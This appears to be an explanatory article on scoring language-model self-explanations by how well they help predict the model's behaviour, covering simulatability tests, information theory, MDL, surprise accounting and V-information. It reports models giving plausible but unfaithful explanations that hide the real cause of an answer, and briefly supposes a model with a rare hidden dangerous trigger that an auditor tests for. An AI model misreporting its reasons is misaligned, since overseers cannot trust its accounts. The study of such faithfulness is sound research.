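# Measuring self-explanations by the predictive information they carry about behaviour

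## What does it mean to judge an explanation by what it lets us predict?

A self-explanation is a text in which a language model states why it gave an answer. Chatbots write them all the time, often unprompted, and most sound reasonable, but it is much harder to find out whether they contain true information about the model. One approach is based on the idea that a good explanation of one answer should make its reader better at guessing the model's answers to related questions. Researchers can then measure the improvement, either in correct guesses or in bits, the unit of information in information theory.

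*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its version of the test with an example about heart disease. One of its prompts describes a man between 40 and 50 whose chest pain is not typical of heart trouble and whose blood pressure, cholesterol and resting electrocardiogram are normal. A language model has to predict whether he has heart disease. Suppose the model answers no and gives the normal test results as its reason. A reader then sees a second patient, identical except that he is twenty years older, and has to guess the model's answer. The test results are still normal, so the reader guesses no again. If the model answers yes, then (leaving chance aside) age made the difference, and the explanation left it out. If the model had added that the first patient was young for heart disease, the reader would have had some reason to expect the change.

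The reader has to predict the model's verdict, not the patient's true condition. A model with poor medical judgement can still explain itself well if its explanation lets the reader predict its mistakes.

The model whose answers need explaining is called the target model. The reader, who may be a person or a second model, is the simulator, and the altered patient is a counterfactual input. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the simulator first guesses from the original input x, the target model's answer y and the counterfactual input x′. It then guesses again with the explanation e added. Nothing else changes, so any rise in accuracy, called the simulatability gain, comes from e. Mayne and colleagues also divide this gain by the largest gain possible to get the normalized simulatability gain.

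### Self-explanations and behaviour

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses the term "self-explanation" because the model that gives the answer also writes the justification. In earlier work, a separate model or algorithm usually produced the explanation. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near one input and shows the user which features carried the most weight.

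Self-explanations include the chain of thought (the reasoning steps a model writes before answering), lists of the words that mattered most, and statements about what would have changed the answer (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*). For example, a model that labels a film review negative might add that it would have labelled the review positive if "boring" had been replaced with "great". A chain of thought can influence the answer because it is part of the text the model uses to produce that answer, but a reason written afterwards cannot. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and they reached the same conclusions when they replaced the explanations with the models' reasoning traces.

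In this literature, a model's behaviour means what it outputs for each input, whatever happens inside it. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) write a model as a function M(x, r) of an input x and a source of randomness r. A language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same input may produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. The behaviour to predict is then the probability of each output given each input. With the randomness switched off, behaviour is a function that gives a single output for each input.

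### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A model has to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It picks "plausible" and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenter swaps the two options, the model picks "implausible" and explains that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws. Either explanation might convince a reader who saw only that one, but neither mentions the order of the options, which was the only thing that changed.

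Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that humans, too, may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He cites college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He worried that developers who tune a system to satisfy users' wish for reasons could, deliberately or not, produce "misleading but plausible explanations".

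Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from other desirable qualities in an explanation and to treat it as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible to meet. A faithful explanation can still be of little use. Madsen and colleagues consider a model that has to black out the words its classification depends on. If it blacked out the whole paragraph, the explanation would count as faithful by their test, because no text would be left to classify, but a human reader would learn almost nothing from it.

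How plausible readers find an explanation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether the explanation helps them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 trained undergraduates, who tried to guess the outputs of classifiers with and without explanations from five methods. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with counterfactual inputs. A composite of the other four methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

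### Testing without the true explanation

Measuring faithfulness directly would require comparing the self-explanation with a correct account of how the model reached its answer, which nobody has. The models have billions of parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues add that many are proprietary, so most outsiders can't use methods that need access to a model's internals. But they can usually send the model another input and observe its output.

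Madsen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the résumé of an applicant for a senior software job who had a bachelor's degree in biology. The model rejected the applicant. The researchers then asked it to edit the résumé, changing at most five words, so that it would accept the applicant, and it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. This edit is an explanation, since it implies that the degree was the obstacle, and it is also a prediction that anyone can check. When the researchers submitted the edited résumé in a new session, the model accepted the applicant. They used a new session because in the old one the model might have answered yes merely to comply with the earlier request.

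Such experiments are easy to run by the standards of other sciences. Holtzman and colleagues note that researchers can store and repeat them, and that observing the model does not disturb it. They also imagine a future architecture, the "Newformer", that shares no components with today's models. Tools designed around the internal parts of current models would probably not work on it, but a test that needs only inputs and outputs would work unchanged.

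### Simulatability

The word "simulatability" first described models simple enough to work through by hand. Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Short decision trees meet this standard, though very deep ones may not. No large language model meets it, whatever explanation accompanies the model.

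*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two tasks for testing explanations. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

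Hase and Bansal turned these proposals into what is now the usual kind of experiment. They defined a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They showed people an input that had already been changed and asked them to predict the model's answer, which is easier to repeat than asking people to invent an edit. They also saw a flaw in forward simulation. A LIME explanation includes the probability that the model gives to each answer, so a reader can copy the answer from it. To fix this, they tested people on different inputs from the ones in the explanations, and compared the results with those from a first round without explanations.

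*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the counterfactual version to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. Its main score, precision, covers only the counterfactual inputs for which the explanation implies an answer. It is the share of those inputs on which people using the explanation correctly guess the model's answer. Precision has no baseline, so an uninformative explanation can score very well if readers would have guessed right anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore went back to subtracting the accuracy of guesses made without the explanation.

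Researchers still differ on what the test measures. Mayne and colleagues present it as a test of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes simulatability as a shift from faithfulness towards usefulness.

### Counting the improvement in bits

Counting correct guesses leaves out how sure the reader was. Information theory provides a way to include this, based on the length of messages. Suppose someone watches the target model and sends each of its yes-or-no verdicts to a colleague in binary digits. If yes and no are equally common and follow no pattern, like tosses of a fair coin, the sender needs at least one digit per verdict, and that amount of information is called one bit.

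When some outcomes are more common than others, giving the common ones shorter codes can shorten the average message. Suppose the model sorts patients into four risk grades, and half of them get grade A, a quarter B, an eighth C and an eighth D. The assistant can send 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D, and the colleague can decode the stream without ambiguity. The average message is 1.75 digits long, whereas a code with equal lengths would need 2. Each length is minus the base-2 logarithm of the grade's probability: −log₂(1/2) = 1, −log₂(1/4) = 2 and −log₂(1/8) = 3. In general, the best code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. Where this is not a whole number, the assistant can approach it on average by encoding long runs of verdicts together.

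Log loss applies the same formula to a forecast. If a reader gives yes a probability of 80 per cent, the loss is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits if the model answers yes and −log₂ 0.2 = 2.32 bits if it answers no. A reader who has no idea and says 50 per cent has a loss of 1 bit either way. Confident mistakes lead to much larger losses. The loss is 6.64 bits for a reader who gave 1 per cent to what then happened, and infinite for one who gave it 0 per cent.

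Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average log loss of a reader whose probabilities match the true frequencies. If the model answers yes for 80 per cent of patients and the reader knows only this, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits per verdict. No reader with the same knowledge can achieve a lower average. An overconfident reader who gives yes a probability of 95 per cent every time has an average loss of 0.92 bits.

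Conditional entropy, H(Y | A), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains when the reader also knows some further fact A. The mutual information, I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces an ideal reader's uncertainty. Suppose that half the patients are over 60, and that the model answers yes for all of them and for 60 per cent of the younger half. Knowing a patient's age group reduces the entropy from 0.722 bits to 0.485, or by about 0.24 bits per verdict. But it doesn't lead to any more correct guesses, because the best guess is yes for both groups, and it is right 80 per cent of the time with or without the patient's age. A fact can therefore carry information about the model's verdicts without improving the accuracy of the reader's best guesses.

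Holtzman and colleagues use mutual information to score general rules about a model, such as a rule that predicts which prompts will make it repeat itself in a loop. They point out that for a model without randomness, the rule with the highest possible score is a complete copy of the model, which predicts everything but doesn't help anyone explain the model.

The idea of measuring explanations by information predates this work on machine learning. The statistician I. J. Good (1960) wanted to sharpen some of the philosopher Karl Popper's proposals. He set out conditions for a measure of explanatory power and concluded that only a monotonic function of the amount of information could satisfy them. *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power* (Roche and Sober, 2022) gives Good's measure as log[Pr(E | H) / Pr(E)], where E is the event and H the hypothesis that explains it. This is the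 log loss on E without the explanation minus the loss with it. If the explanation raises a reader's probability for the verdict from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0.15, and the explanation scores 0.85 bits. An explanation that makes the verdict seem less likely gets a negative score. If the reader's probabilities are accurate, the average score over all cases is the mutual information between explanation and verdict.

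Good's formula scores a hypothesis on the event it explains. Scoring a self-explanation this way would be a mistake, because "I answered no" would get full marks for restating the answer. Hase and Bansal found the same problem in forward simulation. The simulation test can still use Good's formula if it scores the explanation on the model's answers to other inputs.

Roche and Sober have a deeper objection to a whole family of probabilistic measures that includes Good's. One explanation of why a window broke mentions only that a baseball hit it at 65 miles an hour, and another adds that you threw the ball. Given the impact, the throw makes the breakage no more likely, so the two explanations score the same on Good's measure. Roche and Sober think that the longer one explains more, although they have some sympathy with the reply that this depends on what the listener wants to know. A listener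 who wants to know who should pay for the glass needs to hear about the throw, even though it wouldn't improve a forecast based on the impact.

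## How can the value of an explanation be counted in bits?

A self-explanation should help predict many of the target model's other answers, so its score in bits has to be an average over inputs. The scoring rule also has to specify whether a page of explanation gets the same score as a sentence that helps just as much. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a formalism that covers both points.

### Rules about a model

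Holtzman and colleagues define an explanation of a model M as another function, B, which takes the same input and returns a prediction about some feature of the output. For example, if M draws pictures from written descriptions, B might return the probability that the picture contains a dog. They call B a "behaviour", but "rule" is less confusing because "behaviour" usually means the outputs themselves.

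Let X be a random input from some chosen distribution and R a random draw of the model's randomness. The explanatory value of the rule is then the mutual information

I(M(X,R); B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) − H(M(X,R) | B(X)).

The formula applies to a reader who doesn't know the input and learns only the rule's prediction. A rule that returns only yes or no can't score more than one bit per output, even if each output is a page of text. Because mutual information measures association, a yes-or-no rule that is always wrong scores as high as one that is always right. An ideal reader would learn to reverse its predictions, but a reader who trusted them would incur a large log loss.

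A self-explanation becomes a rule of this kind when a reader applies it. Someone who has read "He is young for heart disease" can look at each new patient and give a probability that the model will answer yes. In a simulation test this reader also knows the original patient, the original verdict and the new patient, so the explanation should get credit only for what it adds. Conditional mutual information makes this correction:

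I(Y′; E | X, Y, X′) = H(Y′ | X, Y, X′) − H(Y′ | X, Y, X′, E),

where X and Y are the original input and answer, X′ and Y′ the new ones, and E the explanation. Both formulas assume a reader who makes perfect use of everything available, an assumption that a measure called V-information relaxes.

For a model without randomness, a complete copy, B(X) = M(X, r) for any r, still gets the top score. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate, and they want rules that point to regularities from which researchers can form new hypotheses. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a rule does this, but a penalty for length would at least lower the score of a copy with billions of parameters.

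### Charging for length

The usual way to penalise length comes from the minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen began to develop in 1978. It treats learning as data compression. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004), illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 binary digits. A string that only repeats 0001 can be compressed to a one-line program that prints it. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A string with four times as many zeros as ones falls in between, since a sender who knows the ratio can encode it in about 7,220 bits, or 0.72 bits per digit.

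The receiver must also be told the regularity, which takes bits. A two-part code therefore has a total length of L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis H and L(D | H) is the number needed to send the data D with the help of H. The second term equals the total log loss of H's predictions. Grünwald gives the example of fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but may fit badly. A polynomial with as many coefficients as points can pass through all of them, but its coefficients take many bits to state, and it usually predicts new points badly. The total tends to be shortest for a fairly simple curve that fits well but not perfectly.

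To apply this to a language model, let H be the explanation and D the model's decisions. Holtzman and colleagues first write down a version that adds the length of the rule to the bits needed to encode the model's outputs on every possible input. They reject it because nobody wants to pay for encoding the vast number of outputs that hardly ever occur. Their preferred objective is to choose the rule B that minimises

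|C(B)| + α H(M(X,R) | B(X)),

where |C(B)| is the rule's length under a code C. The weight α sets how much the remaining uncertainty counts against length, and they suggest a larger α when there are many outputs to deal with. If a rule will serve for n independent decisions, the natural choice is α = n. The sum is then the length of a message that contains the rule and all n decisions.

Subtracting the explanation's length from the bits it saves prevents one obvious way to cheat, which is to list the model's next hundred verdicts as the explanation. The list removes all uncertainty about those verdicts, but even in the most efficient code it takes on average as many bits as the reader would have needed to receive the verdicts without it, so it saves no bits overall.

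### When an explanation pays for itself

Suppose a reader guesses the target model's yes-or-no verdicts and is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose too that the reader is calibrated, which here means giving each guess a probability of 70 per cent. The average log loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits per decision. An explanation then raises the reader's accuracy to 90 per cent, and the reader's confidence rises to match. The loss falls to 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, a saving of 0.412 bits per decision. (Experiments mostly report accuracies, and converting those into bits takes further assumptions.)

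Suppose the explanation is a short paragraph of 480 characters. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from their guesses that printed English carries about one bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent figure, based on a language model's predictions on 925 stories. At that rate, the explanation takes 480 bits to encode. It saves 0.4123 bits per decision, and 480 divided by 0.4123 is 1,164.2, so it saves more bits than that only after 1,165 decisions.

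Few self-explanations apply so widely. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on inputs that differed from the original in at most two features, and their example prompt about heart disease lists nine features. If each feature had three possible values, there would be only 162 such patients, 18 with one change and 144 with two. An explanation that helped equally with all of them would save 67 bits, far less than the 480 bits it takes up.

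The explanation may still be valuable, since a doctor doesn't read it to receive the model's verdicts in fewer digits. But a text can greatly improve predictions without compressing anything. To save more bits than it takes to write down, it would have to state something general enough to apply to many more patients.

Subtracting an explanation's length also changes which explanation ranks highest. The table compares three hypothetical explanations. A reader uses each one to predict 2,000 decisions, and would be right 70 per cent of the time without it. Gross saving is the reduction in log loss, and net saving is gross saving minus the explanation's length, counted at one bit per character.

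| Length of explanation | Accuracy with it | Gross saving | Net saving | Gross saving per bit of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | 75% | 140 bits | 110 bits | 4.7 bits |
| 480 characters | 90% | 825 bits | 345 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 1,000 characters | 95% | 1,190 bits | 190 bits | 1.2 bits |

The longest explanation has the largest gross saving, the middle one has the largest net saving, and the shortest one (the length of "He is young for heart disease.") saves the most per bit. The order by net saving depends on how many decisions the reader uses the explanation for. The shortest explanation has the highest net saving up to 1,314 decisions, and the longest has the highest from 2,848 onwards. Below 429 decisions, all three take more bits to state than they save.

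Gross saving measures how much a reader learns from a text, but it doesn't penalise padding. Saving per bit penalises length too heavily, so a brief hint can score best even if the reader learns almost nothing from it. Net saving avoids both problems but requires the number of uses, which nobody knows in ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Simulatability gain and its normalized version ignore length, so they behave like gross saving.

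### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do and scores them with a similar sum. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concerns heuristic explanations, which fall short of proof. Such an explanation rests on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and it can be revised when someone points out more. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will guess a tenth. An explanation's score is its total surprise, which is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of things that had to turn out a certain way for it to hold, counted in bits.

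ARC's worked example is a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It feeds the same eight true-or-false inputs into a top half and a bottom half and joins the halves at a final gate. The circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs, although the arrangement of its gates looks random. With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations could have produced TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

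Suppose someone notices that the final gate is an OR. Given random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three times out of four, so encoding each TRUE now takes log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Encoding the observation takes 1 bit, because the gate was equally likely to be an AND. The total drops to 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates follow a pattern too. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the leftmost layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to output different values, which raises the probability that the final OR gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits, one per pair of wires. With the 1 bit for the OR gate, the total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit.

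The last observation is that each AND gate in the top half is matched by an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. By De Morgan's laws, NOT (P AND Q) is the same as (NOT P) OR (NOT Q), and the same holds with AND and OR exchanged, so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore output TRUE, and so must the final OR gate. The seven pairs of gates add 7 bits to the explanation, bringing it to 23 bits. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

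The pattern of NOT gates had almost no value until someone noticed the pattern of AND and OR gates, and the full explanation needs both. Sentences in a self-explanation can depend on each other in the same way, so scoring each sentence separately could undervalue all of them.

To decide when to stop looking for explanations, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the phenomenon. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and negated it to make the bottom half, so there was no further structure to find. If a network has memorised facts and no explanation has a lower total than a lookup table, ARC accepts the lookup table as the explanation.

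Surprise accounting resembles MDL but has a different purpose. A statistician who applied MDL to the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs would discard the circuit and keep the rule "always output TRUE", which is very short and predicts every case. ARC takes the circuit as given and asks why its particular arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE. This difference matters for self-explanations because "I always answer TRUE" would let a reader predict the circuit perfectly without learning anything about its gates, and conditional mutual information and net saving would both reward that answer.

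ARC hoped to find heuristic explanations automatically, by adjusting their free parameters to minimise the total surprise, but this has proved difficult. After problems with a more formal approach, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) turned to statistical models of a network's internal activations. The simplest would fit a normal distribution to each layer, but explaining arbitrary behaviour would take a much richer class of models.

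A former ARC researcher doubted in 2025 that anyone could define a suitable score. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* points out that a model which continues "Barack" with "Obama" has learned a fact about the world, and its workings can't explain that fact any further. But someone could then dismiss "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as another brute fact. A score that demanded deeper explanations might have the opposite problem. If a model knows that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth, but has no theory connecting them, the search for an explanation could waste effort rediscovering gravity. ARC's executive director replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. It would take only facts about the training data as given, and would prefer those facts to be as simple as possible.

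The director's essay *Returning to ARC* (2026) uses a different measure of success. ARC aims to predict what a network will do by analysing its mechanism and, for the same computing power, to do so more accurately than anyone could by running the network and counting the results. A copy of the model earns no credit under this standard, because running the model is the method to beat. ARC has not achieved this for large networks, and the essay puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

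### Compressing a model's activations

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies two-part codes to a language model's internal state. The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. The paper treats this as a way of sending a message, where the sender transmits the active features and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations.

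In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 65 of 25,000 features are active for each token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, which makes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. Alternatively, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one entry was active at a time. They calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

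The comparison favours the sparse autoencoder, as they acknowledge, because it reconstructs the activations only approximately. The figures also leave out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which do not increase with the amount of text. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 entries with 768 numbers each would take about 154 million bits. Saving 3,971 bits per token would offset this after about 39,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder processes far more text than that, so it can offset the size of its dictionary, while a single self-explanation could never save that many bits.

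Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. When very few features were active at once, the features looked like whole digits copied from the data. When many were active, they looked like small fragments or dots. The shortest description came from features resembling pen strokes, which can appear in several digits. In this experiment at least, choosing the shortest description favoured parts that people find meaningful over memorised examples.

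### The choice of code

A common objection to MDL is that the length of a hypothesis depends on the code used to write it. The 480-character explanation takes 480 bits at one bit per character, but 3,840 bits if a computer stores each character in eight bits, which moves the break-even point from 1,165 decisions to 9,314. Surprise accounting has the same weakness. Noticing the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only possible gates and were equally likely. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and if all of them had been equally likely, it would count as 4 bits.

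Grünwald replies that the code must be chosen before seeing the data, because a code chosen afterwards could represent all the data by the single digit 1. If the code is fixed in advance and one of the candidate hypotheses is true, MDL will find it for many kinds of model, given enough data. With little data, the choice of code may still determine which hypothesis MDL selects.

According to the invariance theorem, the shortest programs that print a given sequence in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by no more than a constant, however long the sequence is. The constant hardly matters over millions of decisions, but it could easily be larger than a 480-bit explanation. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

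Rissanen's later version, which Grünwald calls refined MDL, avoids encoding individual hypotheses. It gives a whole family of hypotheses a single code, chosen so that even in the worst case it is not much longer than the code of the family's best-fitting member. The penalty for complexity then depends on how many different patterns the family can fit. This removes the arbitrariness when comparing a few well-behaved statistical models. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews later extensions. But the explanations a chatbot might write in English don't form a tidy family of this kind. Grünwald also warns that MDL can lead to a bad choice when none of the candidates describes the source of the data well, and a paragraph about a model with billions of parameters can be little more than a rough approximation.

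A practical compromise is to use a particular language model as the code, and to name it before the test. Text that the model predicts well then takes few bits to send. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured such code lengths with four models. Given more than 1,000 characters of preceding text, three of them gave almost identical code lengths for the next character, but with fewer than 100 their code lengths differed considerably. The number of bits per character also kept falling as the preceding text grew to about 10,000 characters, and was higher for poetry than for web pages or Wikipedia articles. So the measured length of a short explanation will depend on the model, the style and the preceding text. It makes sense to count the patient's record and the verdict as preceding text, since the reader has already seen them. An explanation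 that repeats details from the record would then take fewer bits than one that introduces new facts.

### The choice of inputs

The distribution of inputs affects the score as much as the code does. Suppose again that a model answers yes for every patient over 60 and for 60 per cent of younger patients. With the same model and rule, the value of knowing a patient's age group still varies between clinics. It is 0.24 bits per verdict if half the patients are over 60, 0.15 bits if nine in ten are, and zero if all the patients are in one age group.

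One response is to give every possible input the same weight. Holtzman and colleagues call this the mechanistic distribution, because a rule that scored well under it would come close to a full account of how the model works. But most possible strings of characters are gibberish, so the score would mainly reflect how well the rule predicts the model's responses to gibberish, and a rule that perfectly predicts its responses to ordinary English could score almost nothing.

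Simulation tests, at the other extreme, use inputs close to the one being explained. Mayne and colleagues let the experimenter choose these inputs but say that the test's validity depends on the choice. Random edits can produce medically implausible patients, and inputs that are too distant test something other than the explanation. In their example from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore drew their inputs from real records.

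Even with this method, the normalized simulatability gain ranged from 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent on diabetes cases. Those datasets differ in subject as well as in their inputs, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the way test questions are constructed affects both their difficulty and how much the explanations help.

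There may be no neutral distribution of inputs, because the right one depends on what the reader needs to predict. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, and a 480-bit explanation specifies exactly which inputs trigger it. On ordinary inputs, a reader who knows only how rare the behaviour is has an average log loss of about 0.00002 bits per input, so it would take more than 22 million inputs for the explanation to save as many bits as it contains. An auditor worried about this behaviour could instead choose test inputs so that half of them trigger it. The explanation would then save one bit per input, or 480 bits after 480 inputs.

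## How much of that information can a limited reader use?

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could learn from an explanation, but such a reader doesn't need one. Suppose the target model always gives the same answer to the same input, and the reader has its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) and unlimited computing power. This reader can run the model on the new patient and see the answer. An explanation then has no uncertainty left to remove, so the conditional mutual information I(Y′; E | X, Y, X′) is zero for every explanation, good or bad. If the model instead samples its answers at random, the reader can calculate the exact probability of each answer, and an explanation of an earlier answer contains no information about the next random draw.

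Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result for people who make decisions with a model's help, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Their ideal decision-maker knows how the patients' features, the model's predictions and the disease are related, and makes the best use of that knowledge. An explanation computed from the features and the prediction can't improve this person's decisions, because it adds no new information. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes the reader falls short of this ideal.

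Some readers predict a model's behaviour poorly because they lack its weights. Even an ideal reader without the weights could learn from an explanation, which would help it work out which of many possible models it was facing. Other readers have all the information but can't use it. For example, anyone can download the weights of Llama 2, but having them doesn't enable a person to predict its answers. To measure how much an explanation helps such a reader, researchers need a definition that counts only usable information.

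### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so by Shannon's measure they contain as much information about the opponent's plans as the original text does. But someone with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing from them.

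Xu and colleagues represent a reader by a predictive family, V, which is the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes some side information x, or the symbol ∅ if there is none, and returns a probability for every possible outcome y. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that the rules in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], taken over all f in V.

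("Inf" means the lower limit, which some families approach without ever attaining.) V-information is the reduction in this loss when the reader receives X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much lower, and it may also depend on which variable is used to predict the other, which is why the notation has an arrow. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. The input of such a function contains plenty of usable information about the output, but the output contains hardly any about the input.

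The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a rule in V makes a forecast for some input, V must include a rule that makes that same forecast for every input. This lets the reader ignore side information that doesn't help, so V-information is never negative.

The choice of family affects how much V-information the inputs contain. Suppose, for example, that the target model diagnoses heart disease when exactly one of two test results is abnormal, and that each result is independently abnormal in half of the patients. Let V be the set of logistic regressions, which give each abnormal result a fixed number of points and convert the total into a probability using an S-shaped curve. No choice of points can represent the "exactly one" rule. The logistic regression with the lowest log loss gives every patient a probability of 50 per cent. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as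 without the test results, so the two results contain no V-information about the diagnosis.

Suppose each record also has a third entry, which states whether the two results disagree. A logistic regression using only this entry can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. The entry therefore gives this reader 1 bit of usable information, even though it can be computed from the other two.

By the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, no function t can increase the information X carries about Y, so I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). V-information can violate this inequality, because a calculation can make information usable to a reader who couldn't use it before. Decrypting a message does this, and so does adding the entry about disagreement. A self-explanation can have a similar effect by identifying the comparison its reader should make.

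The same entry does not help a reader who can compare the two results unaided, because that reader's loss was already zero. It also does not help a reader who can only answer "50 per cent". The value of an explanation can therefore rise and then fall as the reader becomes more capable.

### Allowing for what the reader already knows

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend V-information to readers who already have some baseline information B, as the reader in a simulation test does:

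I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

The information a limited reader can use is estimated by training two small predictive models, one on B alone and one on B and R together, and subtracting the second model's loss from the first's.

A simpler method would score R and B separately and compare them, but this can undervalue information that only helps in combination. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself doesn't settle it. Used alone, this representation predicts parts of speech worse than the word does, even though it supplies just what the word lacks. The two methods also gave different results on ELMo, an early language model. With separate scoring, the information about parts of speech beyond the word itself fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. With the conditional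 measure, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline was in information that the word already supplied. A self-explanation such as "I made an exception because of his age" likewise means little without the patient's record, and the conditional measure counts what it adds to that record.

The quantity to estimate for a self-explanation is I_V(E → Y′ | X, Y, X′). It has the same form as the conditional mutual information, but uses the best reader in V instead of the ideal reader.

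V-information is an average, and researchers often want to know how much a particular explanation helped in a particular case. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define a pointwise version:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where g is the best rule in the family without the input and g′ is the best rule with it. This is Good's measure with the best rules in the family supplying the probabilities. Its average over all cases is the V-information, although single cases can be negative.

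Ethayarajh and colleagues used their measure to find which examples in a dataset are hard for a given language model. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled. In all three datasets they compared, predictions tended to become incorrect when the score fell below about 0.5 bits. They also warn that an example's score depends on the dataset it belongs to. The review "That was great!" can have one score among restaurant reviews and another among film reviews, even with the same model.

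### REV

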